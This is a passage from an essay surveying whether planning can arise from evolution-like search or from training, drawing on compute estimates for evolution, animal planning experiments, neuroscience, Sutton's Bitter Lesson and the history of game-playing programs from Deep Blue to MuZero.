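Even if evolution wasn't lucky, it was an enormous search. Shulman and Bostrom estimate its size by counting neurons. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiply this by ten to include all other animals. They estimate that simulating 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years of evolution in a single year would take a computer running at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is. The lower figure looks a thousand times too small, because the inputs they list multiply out to 10³⁴. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the published range comes to a total of 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

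The best-known estimate is the "evolution anchor" in a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who tried to forecast when AI would transform the world from the computing power it would need. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation. She assumes that nervous systems have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, that some 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment, and that the average one did as much computing as a nematode worm, about 10⁴ operations a second:

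10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The arithmetic is right, though each input is a rough guess. Cotra's starting figure of 600 million years is nearer 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which would double the total. In an unpolished draft, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt instead start with the solar energy that reaches the Earth and estimate how much computing it could support at the efficiency of a human body or brain. Their upper limits are 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, somewhat below Cotra's figure but close, given how different the methods are.

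For comparison, the largest training run that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column of the table shows how long after that date it would take to close the gap if the largest run grew fivefold every year.

| Estimate of evolution's computing | Total FLOP | Multiple of the largest run | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
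| Shulman and Bostrom, low end as published | 3 × 10³⁸ | 6 × 10¹¹ | 17 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, lower limit | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10¹³ | 19 |
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 20 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 35 |

Growth can't continue at that rate for 20 years unless computing becomes far cheaper. According to a summary by Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, which would make it about 300 times cheaper over 20 years. Spending would still have to grow by a factor of almost 10¹². A run that cost $100 million at the start would end up costing hundreds of thousands of times what the whole world produces in a year, so nobody is going to repeat evolution neuron by neuron.

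Nobody needs to rerun evolution to produce a planner. Most of the computing in Cotra's estimate for evolution took place in worms, which were finding food and mates. Much of natural selection also acts on traits such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Engineers can avoid this waste, and they can use training methods that extract more information from each trial than survival does. Shulman and Bostrom think the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and see no good way to narrow this down. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10% in her forecast. Her other anchors range from about 10²⁸ FLOP, based on the computing a human brain does while growing up, to about 10³⁷.

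The figure of 10⁴¹ is therefore best read as an upper limit on the computation needed for one wasteful route to human-level intelligence, and a planner for a single kind of puzzle should need far less. The limit may be too low, because it covers only the animals' brains. Sempere objects that a simulation would also need a world for the animals to live in. He estimates that running the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ operations a second. One such world shared by all the animals would add practically nothing to the total, but a separate world for each worm would multiply it by 50 million. Shulman and Bostrom expect a simple artificial environment to work better than a copy of nature. If evolution needed many planets to produce human-level intelligence once, though, the limit would have to be multiplied by the number of planets.

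### When planning pays

A search for planners that used less computing power would need an environment in which planning improves the score. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) used a simulated chase to look for such environments. The idea came from the history of vertebrates, which began to move onto land about 380 million years ago. Animals can see roughly 100 times farther in air than in water, so a land animal has time to consider what a distant predator might do.

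In the simulation, a prey animal on a grid of 15 by 15 squares tries to reach a safe square at least 14 moves away. A predator that is 1.5 times as fast on average chases it three-quarters of the time and moves at random for the rest. The prey uses one of two methods:

- Planning: before each move, it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search AlphaZero uses, over as many as 5,000 future states. That lets it look about six moves ahead.
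- Habit: it picks a complete route that has worked before and follows it to the end, whatever the predator does. Routes that have earned more reward are more likely to be chosen.

Mugan and MacIver represented open water as an empty grid and let simulated prey see one to five squares ahead. Planning farther ahead helped more when the prey could see farther. But the successful routes were nearly all alike, running along the edges of the grid, and prey that repeated those routes survived about as often as prey that planned, with no significant difference at any visual range.

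To model land, Mugan and MacIver scattered obstacles over 200 grids at ten levels of clutter and let the prey see as far as the obstacles allowed. Habit again did as well as planning on nearly empty grids and on very crowded ones. Planning was clearly better at medium levels of clutter, where the prey could hide behind obstacles or lure the predator one way and escape another, and the right move depended on where the predator had gone. When they limited the prey's sight to one, three or five squares on the grids with the most varied routes, planning lost its advantage over habit with full sight.

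They then matched the grids to real habitats by comparing the pattern of gaps between obstacles. Planning had a significant advantage only on grids that resembled land, especially those with patches of open ground and cover, as in a savanna. It had none on grids that resembled coastal waters or coral reefs. Prey that planned only when entering or crossing well-connected areas, and relied on habit elsewhere, did about as well as prey that planned all the time.

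This agrees with Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, in which internal search becomes worthwhile when there are too many different situations to prepare for one by one. But nothing evolves in the simulation, which measures how much planning helps an animal that can already plan. Mugan and MacIver gave the prey a hand-written planner, a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator, and ignored the time and energy that planning takes. The comparison with habit is also unusual, because the stored routes came from the planner's own successes. They did this so that both methods would start with the same knowledge, but an animal that learned habits by trial and error might do worse. Only the prey could plan, because simulating two planners took too much computing.

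The simulation supports the claim that selection favors planning when events could unfold in several ways and the animal can see enough of what is coming in time to act. It also suggests that adding compute to a search will do little to produce planners if a few fixed routines already achieve the best possible score. Mugan and MacIver suspect that planning first evolved in calmer settings, such as when early mammals found their way around new territory by smell, and was only later used in chases.

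### Do apes and ravens plan?

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, describes in detail two experiments published in *Science* that are among the best-known evidence for planning in non-human animals, and argues that neither shows planning.

In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call published an experiment on planning in apes. They taught orangutans and bonobos to use a tool, either a tube or a hook, to get a reward from an apparatus. Then they blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose from the useful tool and three useless objects. The ape had to leave the room for an hour, or 14 hours in one test. If it had taken the right tool, it could use it when it returned. The apes chose correctly more often than the 25% expected by chance.

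In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported similar results with ravens. The birds learned to get food by dropping a stone into an apparatus and by trading a bottle cap with a human. They later chose the stone or cap from among useless objects, though they couldn't use it for 15 minutes or, in one test, 17 hours. They usually did so even when the options included a small piece of food.

It looks as if these animals imagined a future in which they would need the tool. Lind's alternative is that the tool had become attractive in itself. His model stores a value *v* for each action in each situation and a value *w* for each situation. After an action leads to a new situation, the model changes them by

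Δ*v* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)  and  Δ*w* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

where *u*′ is the inborn value of the new situation (food has one, a stone doesn't), *w*′ is its learned value, and α sets the speed of learning. Lind set α to 0.2 and the value of the good food to 6. If the apparatus starts with a learned value of zero, one success raises it to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. On the next trial, picking up the stone leads to the apparatus, so picking up the stone gains some of that value. With enough repetitions the stone becomes worth nearly as much as the food. A small piece of food, which Lind valued at 2, can't compete. Dog trainers use the same effect when they reward a dog with a click that it has learned to associate with food.

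Lind put 500 simulated animals through each experiment. They chose the useful objects well above chance and usually passed over the small reward. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as real ravens had done better than real apes, because they got more training and had already learned that the other objects were useless. When Lind removed the learned value *w* from the model, it could no longer reproduce the results.

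The real ravens did better with the stone than the model predicts, perhaps because they had grown up handling objects around people. The model also overestimates how well two new apes did in a control test, where Mulcahy and Call gave them the reward for bringing back the tool but didn't let them use it. The apes brought the right tool only 2 times in 16. Mulcahy and Call took this as a sign that the other apes had been planning to use the tool. Lind replies that the link between tool and reward was less clear in this test, so the apes had less chance to learn it. The test had only two apes, so it is hard to say who is right.

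Part of the disagreement is about the word "planning". Osvath and Kabadayi define flexible planning as making decisions about futures the animal cannot sense, in areas where it has no inborn predisposition. Lind's model meets that definition without predicting or comparing any outcomes, so an animal that meets it might not be planning in the stricter sense. Lind claims only that nobody can rule this out. His argument is weaker when he cites programs that beat people at chess and Go as examples of what associative learning can do, because AlphaZero also relied on a hand-written tree search.

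Other studies have not settled the matter. *Great apes can defer exchange* reports that chimpanzees and orangutans can keep an object to trade later, but notes that heavy training could have led them to choose it. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020), crows saw a baited apparatus, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. They picked the tool that suited the task ahead. A single stored value for each tool wouldn't explain this, but a crow could still have learned which tool goes with which apparatus. *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of research on birds, cites chicks that walk around a barrier to reach something without having practised. This is evidence for some ability besides associative learning, but not necessarily for planning.

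The evidence from rodents is better. Rats press a lever less after its food becomes unpalatable, and the mice that Pereira and colleagues studied found short routes to goals that changed on every trial. Mugan and MacIver cite brain recordings by Adam Johnson and David Redish of rats that paused at a junction in a maze. While a rat stood still, the brain activity that represents its position moved ahead of it, as if along the path it might take. A rat would not need such activity to choose between turns by a stored value for each.

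If birds plan too, they seem to use counterparts of the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, the brain regions that mammals use. Mugan and MacIver report less evidence of planning in reptiles, which are more closely related to birds than mammals are. Planning may therefore have evolved separately in birds and mammals, from brain regions that their common ancestor already had, though researchers have generally looked less hard for planning in reptiles than in ravens.

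## How far the training of machines resembles evolution

Evolution changes brains indirectly, by changing the genomes that contain instructions for growing them. Each brain then learns throughout the animal's life. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) describes this as two nested loops, an outer one that runs over generations and an inner one within a single life. Training a neural network usually involves only one loop, which adjusts the weights directly. What evolution implies about machines therefore depends on whether that loop corresponds to evolution, lifetime learning, or a mixture of the two.

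### Point by point

The table compares both loops with the two main ways of training current AI systems. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. RL often follows pretraining, but it can also start from random weights.

| | Evolution | Learning in a lifetime | Pretraining on text | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | the genome | connections in the brain | the network's weights | the network's weights |
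| Score | number of offspring | the brain's own rewards and prediction errors | accuracy in predicting the next token | reward chosen by engineers |
| Feedback | one result per life | continuous | one error per token | often one number per attempt |
| Starting point | the parents' genomes | a brain with much innate structure | random weights in a designed network | random weights or a pretrained network |
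| What carries over | genes | whatever others pick up through culture | weights and text, both easy to copy | weights, easy to copy |

Pretraining gets far more information from each step than evolution does. What happens in an animal's life affects natural selection only by changing how many descendants the animal leaves. In pretraining, every token produces an error, which gradient descent uses to calculate which way to shift every weight.

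RL is closer to evolution in this respect, and Zador describes evolution as a kind of RL in which the reward is the number of offspring. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, complained in an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), that this feedback is weak. Suppose a model makes a hundred attempts at a maths problem and three reach the right answer. RL then makes every step of those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt.

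Evolution and training also select for different things. In *The space of minds* (2025), Karpathy traces animals' drives for dominance and reproduction to natural selection in a dangerous physical world, and says that language models owe much more to "commercial evolution", which favours solving users' problems. This difference could make planners easier to produce by training than by evolution, because engineers can choose tasks that are very hard to do well without planning, while most animals have survived with little or none.

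### Training as evolution

Zador thinks that training a network does much of what evolution did for animals, because animals are born with many abilities instead of learning them. A colt walks within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. When foster mothers of another species raise deer mice, the young still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Learning from labelled examples can't explain much of what children know either. One system for answering questions about pictures trained on more than ten million question-answer pairs, and a child would have to ask a question every second for almost four months to get as many.

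A species that performs a skill almost perfectly at birth will lose fewer young than one that needs a month of practice. Learning helps when the world changes faster than a species can evolve. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

When a network starts with random weights, its training has to do the work of both evolution and learning within a lifetime. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" might be as accurate a name for this as "supervised learning", the usual term for training on examples labelled with the right answers. If he is right, a planner has to come from a long search carried out during training, though he allows that this search may be much faster than natural evolution.

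Evolution also has to store its results in very little space. The human genome has about three billion letters, which can hold less than a gigabyte. Zador puts the brain at 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a full wiring diagram needs at least

10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

Listing every connection in a human brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, so the genome must contain rules for wiring a brain instead. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. A short rule can produce a complicated result. One of his examples is an instruction to search for the best Go-playing network, starting from only the rules of the game, which fairly describes a training run.

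A genome has no room for a table of what to do in every situation, so any ability to plan that an animal inherits must take a compact form. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a preference for short programs can favour planners, and evolution seems to face a much stronger version of that pressure than training does. A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 200 times the capacity of the human genome, so it has plenty of room for heuristics.

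Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tried the idea on artificial networks. Their genome was a small network that takes the labels of any two neurons in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. They repeatedly trained the large network on a task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and used its output as the large network's new starting point. When the small network used 1,973 numbers to encode the large network's 636,010, the large network read 94% of handwritten digits correctly before any further training, compared with about 98% for an ordinary trained network. In a shooting game, a network compressed by a factor of about 3,500 still played nearly perfectly before further training.

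On photographs of things like cars and cats, the compressed networks started at a higher level but learned no faster, following the same learning curve as the others from there. Compression did speed up adaptation when Shuvaev and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah to run and then made gravity 50% stronger. The compressed network adapted faster than a full copy of an uncompressed one, which had learned to earn its reward by tumbling and sliding and had to unlearn this first.

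These results make it plausible that a short code can carry a skill, but none of the tasks clearly requires planning. Unlike biology, the method uses gradient descent for both loops and feeds learned weights back into the genome. An animal's acquired skills don't enter its genes this way.

Zador's most useful example for planning is the map of space in the hippocampus. Young rats form such a map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the machinery for making maps must be innate, although the content of each map comes from experience. Brain recordings suggest that rats use these maps to plan routes. If they do, their planning depends on both evolved machinery and what they learn during their lives.

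People design part of the structure of artificial networks. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, borrow from the structure of the visual cortex. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) notes that artificial evolution had not yet systematically discovered powerful network designs. So far, human researchers seem to have done much of the designing that evolution did for brains. A training run that produces a planner has therefore achieved less than evolution did, because it began from a starting point that people chose.

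### Training as learning within a lifetime

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) says he thinks lifetime learning is a better guide to AI training than evolution is, though he adds that this is a very low bar. He argues against the forecast that AI abilities will jump suddenly once training produces an internal learning process much faster than training itself. People who expect this "sharp left turn" often point out that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain, and that people then built a technological civilisation in a tiny fraction of that time.

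Pope's explanation is that almost everything animals learned during evolution was lost when they died. Even if a brain updates itself only twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution takes one step. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, learning began to accumulate across generations. If only one part in 10,000 survived each generation, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as the genome. This figure assumes that a brain update is worth at least as much as a step of evolution. That is a guess, but the gap is so large that the conclusion would hold even if the guess were badly wrong.

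Pope argues that AI training has no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover. Developers put most of their compute into one large network instead of running millions of small ones and deleting them. For GPT-4, OpenAI predicted some aspects of performance from models that had used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Researchers have also built systems with an inner and an outer loop. In one well-known method, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times more compute than the outer one, and a later study got about the same results after removing nearly all of the inner loop. These ratios are all far below a billion. Pope still thinks progress could speed up sharply if AI systems contribute to AI research or collect their own training data.

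If Pope is right, the enormous amount of computation evolution needed is little guide to how much it would take to train a planner. Gradient descent changes weights directly, much as experience changes the connections in a brain, so a planner could form within a single training run. But a child who learns to plan starts with a brain that evolution has prepared. Lifetime learning is therefore evidence that a well-prepared system can learn to plan, but it doesn't show how much preparation a network needs.

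Pope also concludes that, once we understand why human progress accelerated, evolution provides no evidence about the pace of AI development. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this "quite a leap", because fully explaining one episode doesn't make the whole of evolution useless as evidence. The criticism seems fair. In any case, Pope's argument is about the speed of progress, so it doesn't affect the claim that a blind search can produce a planner.

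Richard Sutton also takes lifetime learning as the model, but he focuses on the part humans share with other animals. In the *Richard Sutton* episode of Patel's podcast (2025), he said that animals learn by trying things and predicting what will happen next, and that nothing in nature corresponds to supervised learning. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel replied with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic involves so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so young hunters have to imitate their elders. Sutton agreed, but he regards imitation as a small addition to trial and error.

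Sutton argues that an agent needs a world model, which it builds by acting and watching the results. It learns this model from everything it senses, which partly answers Karpathy's complaint that reward alone carries too little information. An agent could acquire such a model within one lifetime and use it to plan. It would need no human examples, which is one reason Sutton is sceptical of language models. Engineers could then copy the trained agent, so each new one would not have to start from scratch as a child does.

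Zador and Sutton disagree mainly about how much has to be in place before trial and error works. Karpathy is closer to Zador. He points out that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born, and argues that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing. He also thinks people use reinforcement learning mostly for movements such as throwing a ball, and hardly at all for solving problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, disagrees, because he finds that he predicts people's behavior, including his own, better when he assumes they do use it to solve problems. Neither of them cites an experiment. The mice that found short routes on their first day in a maze had certainly learned its layout, as Sutton would expect, but they may have learned it so quickly because they were born with the ability to make maps.

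### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Karpathy proposed a third comparison in his essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (October 2025), where he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". A network with billions of weights needs a great deal of detailed feedback to get started, and nobody is going to rerun evolution to provide it. Pretraining instead teaches the network to predict documents from the internet, which gives it a starting point from which RL can work. Karpathy calls the resulting systems ghosts because they come from imitating what people have written rather than from the process that shaped animals.

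At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that starts from scratch presses keys and clicks more or less at random, so it almost never earns a reward it could learn from. Karpathy now thinks the project came far too early. The computer-using agents of 2025 start from a language model instead.

According to Hanna and Corrado, RL will teach an agent to think only if the agent already contains a better way of behaving. Human text could supply one, because it contains recipes, travel plans, chess commentary and proofs, often with the writer's reasons for rejecting the alternatives. A language model might therefore copy how to plan from people, and RL would only need to make the model do it more often and more reliably.

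Patel objected that evolution mainly gives animals a way of acquiring knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both, because the model learns facts and also develops general procedures, such as learning a new pattern from examples in its prompt. He suspects that the facts hold models back, because models rely on them too much and do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove most of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

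A model can't memorise everything it reads. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and Patel calculated that its weights have room for only about 0.07 bits per token. That puts some pressure on the model to find general patterns, as the genomic bottleneck does for animals. But the pressure is uneven, because some text appears much more often than the rest. Karpathy notes that language models can recite passages from their training text, so a model may simply store a plan that appears often enough.

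Under Karpathy's comparison, planners seem to need much less computing power to produce than evolution would suggest. But the people who wrote the training text could already plan. A model that learned planning from their text would be good evidence that training can transfer the ability to a machine, and weaker evidence that a search rewarded only for results could have found it without human examples.

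### Predictions that experiments can check

If only something like evolution's slow outer search can produce planners, then a single model-free RL run of ordinary size, starting from random weights and without human examples, should fail to produce one. One well-established exception would refute this. Critics could still credit the network's layout, which people chose, so it would also help to know whether networks with plainer layouts also learn to plan.

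Sutton's account predicts that an agent trained by trial and error will develop a world model, which researchers can look for with probes and interventions. If they find none in an agent that behaves competently, a large set of heuristics becomes the more likely explanation for its behavior, although they may have looked in the wrong place.

The idea that language models get their planning from text is harder to test, because nobody can read all the text they were trained on. A model that mostly recalls plans should do much worse when the same problem appears in unfamiliar words or with different rules, while a model that has learned a general procedure should be affected less. Comparing a model before and after RL can help show which abilities came from text and which came from reward. If the model sometimes solved a problem before RL, it already had the necessary steps available. If it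 consistently solves problems after RL that it never solved before, even in a very large number of attempts, that would suggest RL added something new.

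## The record of hand-built knowledge against general methods in AI

Zador concludes from biology that a learner needs a lot of structure before it starts learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from 70 years of AI research. He claimed that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin.

His explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Someone with a fixed amount of computing power can improve a program mainly by adding knowledge to it. But soon after a typical research project ends, far more computing power becomes available, and programs that can use it pull ahead. Sutton bases the lesson on four observations:

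1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton grants that building in human knowledge and relying on computation need not conflict. He thinks they do in practice, because researchers have limited time, grow attached to one approach, and complicate their programs in ways that make extra computing power harder to use.

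His examples come from four fields. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, and later replaced them with networks that learn what to look for.

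Sutton uses "search" to mean a procedure that a programmer wrote. In his chess example, a program that relied on hand-written look-ahead outperformed programs that relied more on hand-written heuristics, so the example is no evidence that training alone can produce a planner. Much of the argument about the essay is over whether a hand-written search counts as a general method or as built-in knowledge.

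The claim is also hard to test. In his notes on the essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen objects that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred.

### How much of the progress came from computing power

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) quantified part of the claim, using records from five fields to measure how closely performance followed computing power.

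| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times more computing | Share of variation that computing explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | error smaller by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's offshore oil drilling | 33 | success rate up by 43 percentage points | 85% |

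Elo points measure playing strength, and a player rated 242 points above an opponent should score about 80% against them. The drilling figures leave out a downward trend, because companies drill the easiest sites first.

In all five fields, steady improvement took exponentially more computing. In games, this is partly because each extra move of look-ahead multiplies the number of positions to check. With ten possible moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means checking a million.

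The percentages attributed to computing power include some gains from better software, because hardware and software improved over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields tested the effect of computing power directly. Deep Blue's designers, for example, estimated while planning their machine that ten times the speed was worth 200 Elo points, not far below the 242 in the table. But better software could also do a great deal without faster machines. Thompson and colleagues cite a test showing that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994 PC, with far less computing power than Deep Blue had.

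The shares also depend on the scale. When Thompson and colleagues took the logarithm of performance as well, the share for Go rose to 63% and the share for chess fell to 80%.

A bigger problem for Sutton's argument is that computing power and built-in knowledge can work together. Weather forecasting programs, for example, solve equations that physicists wrote, and they improved greatly with faster computers. Trained networks such as DeepMind's GraphCast have since matched or beaten these programs, but they learned from past weather records that physics-based models had helped fill in.

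In Go, on the other hand, other general methods probably account for some of the variation that computing power doesn't explain. Plaat recalls in *Learning to Play* (2020) that game programmers since the 1950s had believed in checking every move as far ahead as possible. Monte Carlo tree search, which arrived in 2006, samples moves partly at random and deliberately skips some, and it worked much better in Go. Programs then stalled at the level of strong amateurs until DeepMind added neural networks. Neither advance relied mainly on knowledge of Go, so Sutton could cite both in support of his view.

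### What people built in, from Deep Blue to MuZero

Game programs make it possible to follow the change part by part. The table shows what people supplied and what the programs learned.

| Program | Rules | Judging positions | What it learned from | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | given | hand-written | very little learning | hand-written |
| AlphaGo (2016) | given | learned, with some hand-designed inputs | human games, then self-play | hand-written |
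| AlphaZero (2017) | given | learned | self-play | hand-written |
| MuZero (2019) | learned | learned | its own play | hand-written |
| Stockfish (since 2023) | given | learned | positions scored by chess programs | hand-written |

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, combined a search function that looked ahead with an evaluation function that scored each position. Plaat traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, but Nielsen points out that it also contained a lot of chess knowledge. Its evaluation used roughly 8,000 features, many of which its designers took from expert analysis of games that earlier versions had lost. One feature gave a rook stuck behind its own pawn about half the credit it would get for a clear path if the pawn might move out of the way by capturing something. The designers thought this feature was critical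 in the second game against Kasparov.

Deep Blue was a hybrid, and in 1997 that may have been the only way to win. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly at the time, and a rough calculation supports him. AlphaZero's chess training used 5,000 specialised chips for nine hours, each performing up to 9.2 × 10¹³ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 performed about 10¹² operations a second, so it would have needed about 470 years. Deep Blue was much weaker than AlphaZero, but even one per cent of that training would have taken almost five years.

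To build AlphaGo, DeepMind trained a network to predict the moves in about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, and then improved it through self-play. A second network learned to judge positions by estimating who would win. Both networks guided a Monte Carlo tree search. People still supplied some Go knowledge, such as whether a common capturing sequence called a ladder would work. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

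In 2017 DeepMind removed the human games and most of the Go knowledge. The new version, AlphaGo Zero, beat the one that had played Lee by 100 games to none. DeepMind also measured how well its network played without any search:

- AlphaGo Zero with search: 5,185 Elo points
- AlphaGo Zero's network alone: 3,055
- the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, with search: 3,144

Taken literally, the first two ratings mean that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Elo ratings are unreliable for gaps that large, but the hand-written search clearly contributed a great deal. The last two ratings show that the network's learned judgement, without look-ahead, was nearly as strong as a program that had beaten a professional using search.

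AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its network learned to evaluate chess positions well enough that it beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second, though it used far more calculation to evaluate each one. In 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest.

MuZero also learned the rules. One part of its network turns the current position into an internal state. Another predicts the next internal state and any reward after an action. A third estimates which actions are promising and how much reward is still to come. The tree search runs on these predicted states, which don't have to resemble board positions as long as they lead to accurate predictions of rewards, values and moves.

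MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a record on 57 Atari video games. It still needed a list of the legal moves in the current position, though not in the future positions it simulated. DeepMind trained it separately for each game, and engineers still wrote the search algorithm.

Stockfish came to a similar combination of learned evaluation and hand-written search, but it started with both parts written by hand. Volunteers had spent years refining them. In 2020 they added a small network to judge positions, which they first trained on millions of positions that Stockfish itself had scored, so human chess knowledge entered the network indirectly. The developers reported that the new version typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the old one. In 2023 they deleted the hand-written evaluation but kept the search, which includes many hand-written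 rules about which moves to examine less deeply.

Learning produced better judgments of positions than hand-built knowledge did, even where people had spent decades refining that knowledge, which is good evidence for Sutton's view. The planning procedure was the last part still built by hand. Because all of these programs kept it, they can't show whether learning could have replaced it too. Experiments with agents that have no built-in planner can test that.

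### A learning rule found by machine

People usually also write the learning rules, such as the one Guez and colleagues used. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Junhyuk Oh, Gregory Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Nature*, 2025) describes a way to find such rules automatically.

Their rule is a neural network. It takes as input an agent's predictions, actions and rewards over a stretch of play, and produces targets for the agent's future actions and predictions. Many agents learn by this rule in different games. Gradient descent then adjusts the rule so that the agents get more reward, and the cycle repeats. As with evolution in Zador's account, an outer loop improves how learning works in an inner one.

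The rule found using 57 Atari games earned a higher overall score on those games than any published method, including MuZero, and its agents did so without a tree search. The rule also beat leading methods on some games that were not used to find it. This second result matters more, because a rule could be specially suited to the games it was developed on. Another version, found using 103 environments, came close to MuZero on Sokoban.

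Sutton's lesson predicts this kind of result, since a search found a better rule than experts had. But people chose the training games, the design of the networks and the general form of the rule. They also required every agent to estimate how much reward each action would bring, an idea that took researchers decades to develop. The outer loop still uses learning methods that people designed.

### Has the human knowledge gone, or just moved?

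The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay about a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers still rely on human ingenuity but have moved it into the design of networks, training data and computer chips. He called it sleight of hand not to count this work.

Brooks's main example is the convolutional network, which people designed to recognise an object anywhere in a picture. He expected that making a network learn this too would increase the computation required by many orders of magnitude. Sutton notes in his summary of progress in vision that modern networks keep convolution, although he advises researchers not to build in symmetries.

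Later work partly answered Brooks. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested a network that cuts a picture into squares and has to learn how the squares relate. After training on 1.3 million images, it did worse than comparable convolutional networks. After training on about 300 million, it did better than the best of them and took less computing to train. The idea built into convolutional networks helped most when data was scarce, which roughly matches Sutton's second and third observations. But replacing it took over 200 times as many labelled images, and people or their software had to supply the labels.

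In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), a podcast interview from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton said that his lesson leaves plenty of room for sophisticated algorithms, provided they improve with more computation instead of more human input. This answers much of Brooks's complaint about human ingenuity, but it makes the lesson more modest. On this reading, people may put as much thought as they like into how a system learns, but should be wary of telling it what to conclude.

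Brooks also complained that computers in self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts while a human brain uses 20, and that chips were no longer improving as fast as before. Nielsen agreed that progress was slowing but still expected computing to become perhaps a million times cheaper over the next few decades. So far, developers have kept increasing the size of the largest training runs, partly by spending more. Thompson and colleagues' results suggest that developers can't keep doing this indefinitely, because if computing stops getting cheaper, each further improvement of the same size will cost several times more than the last.

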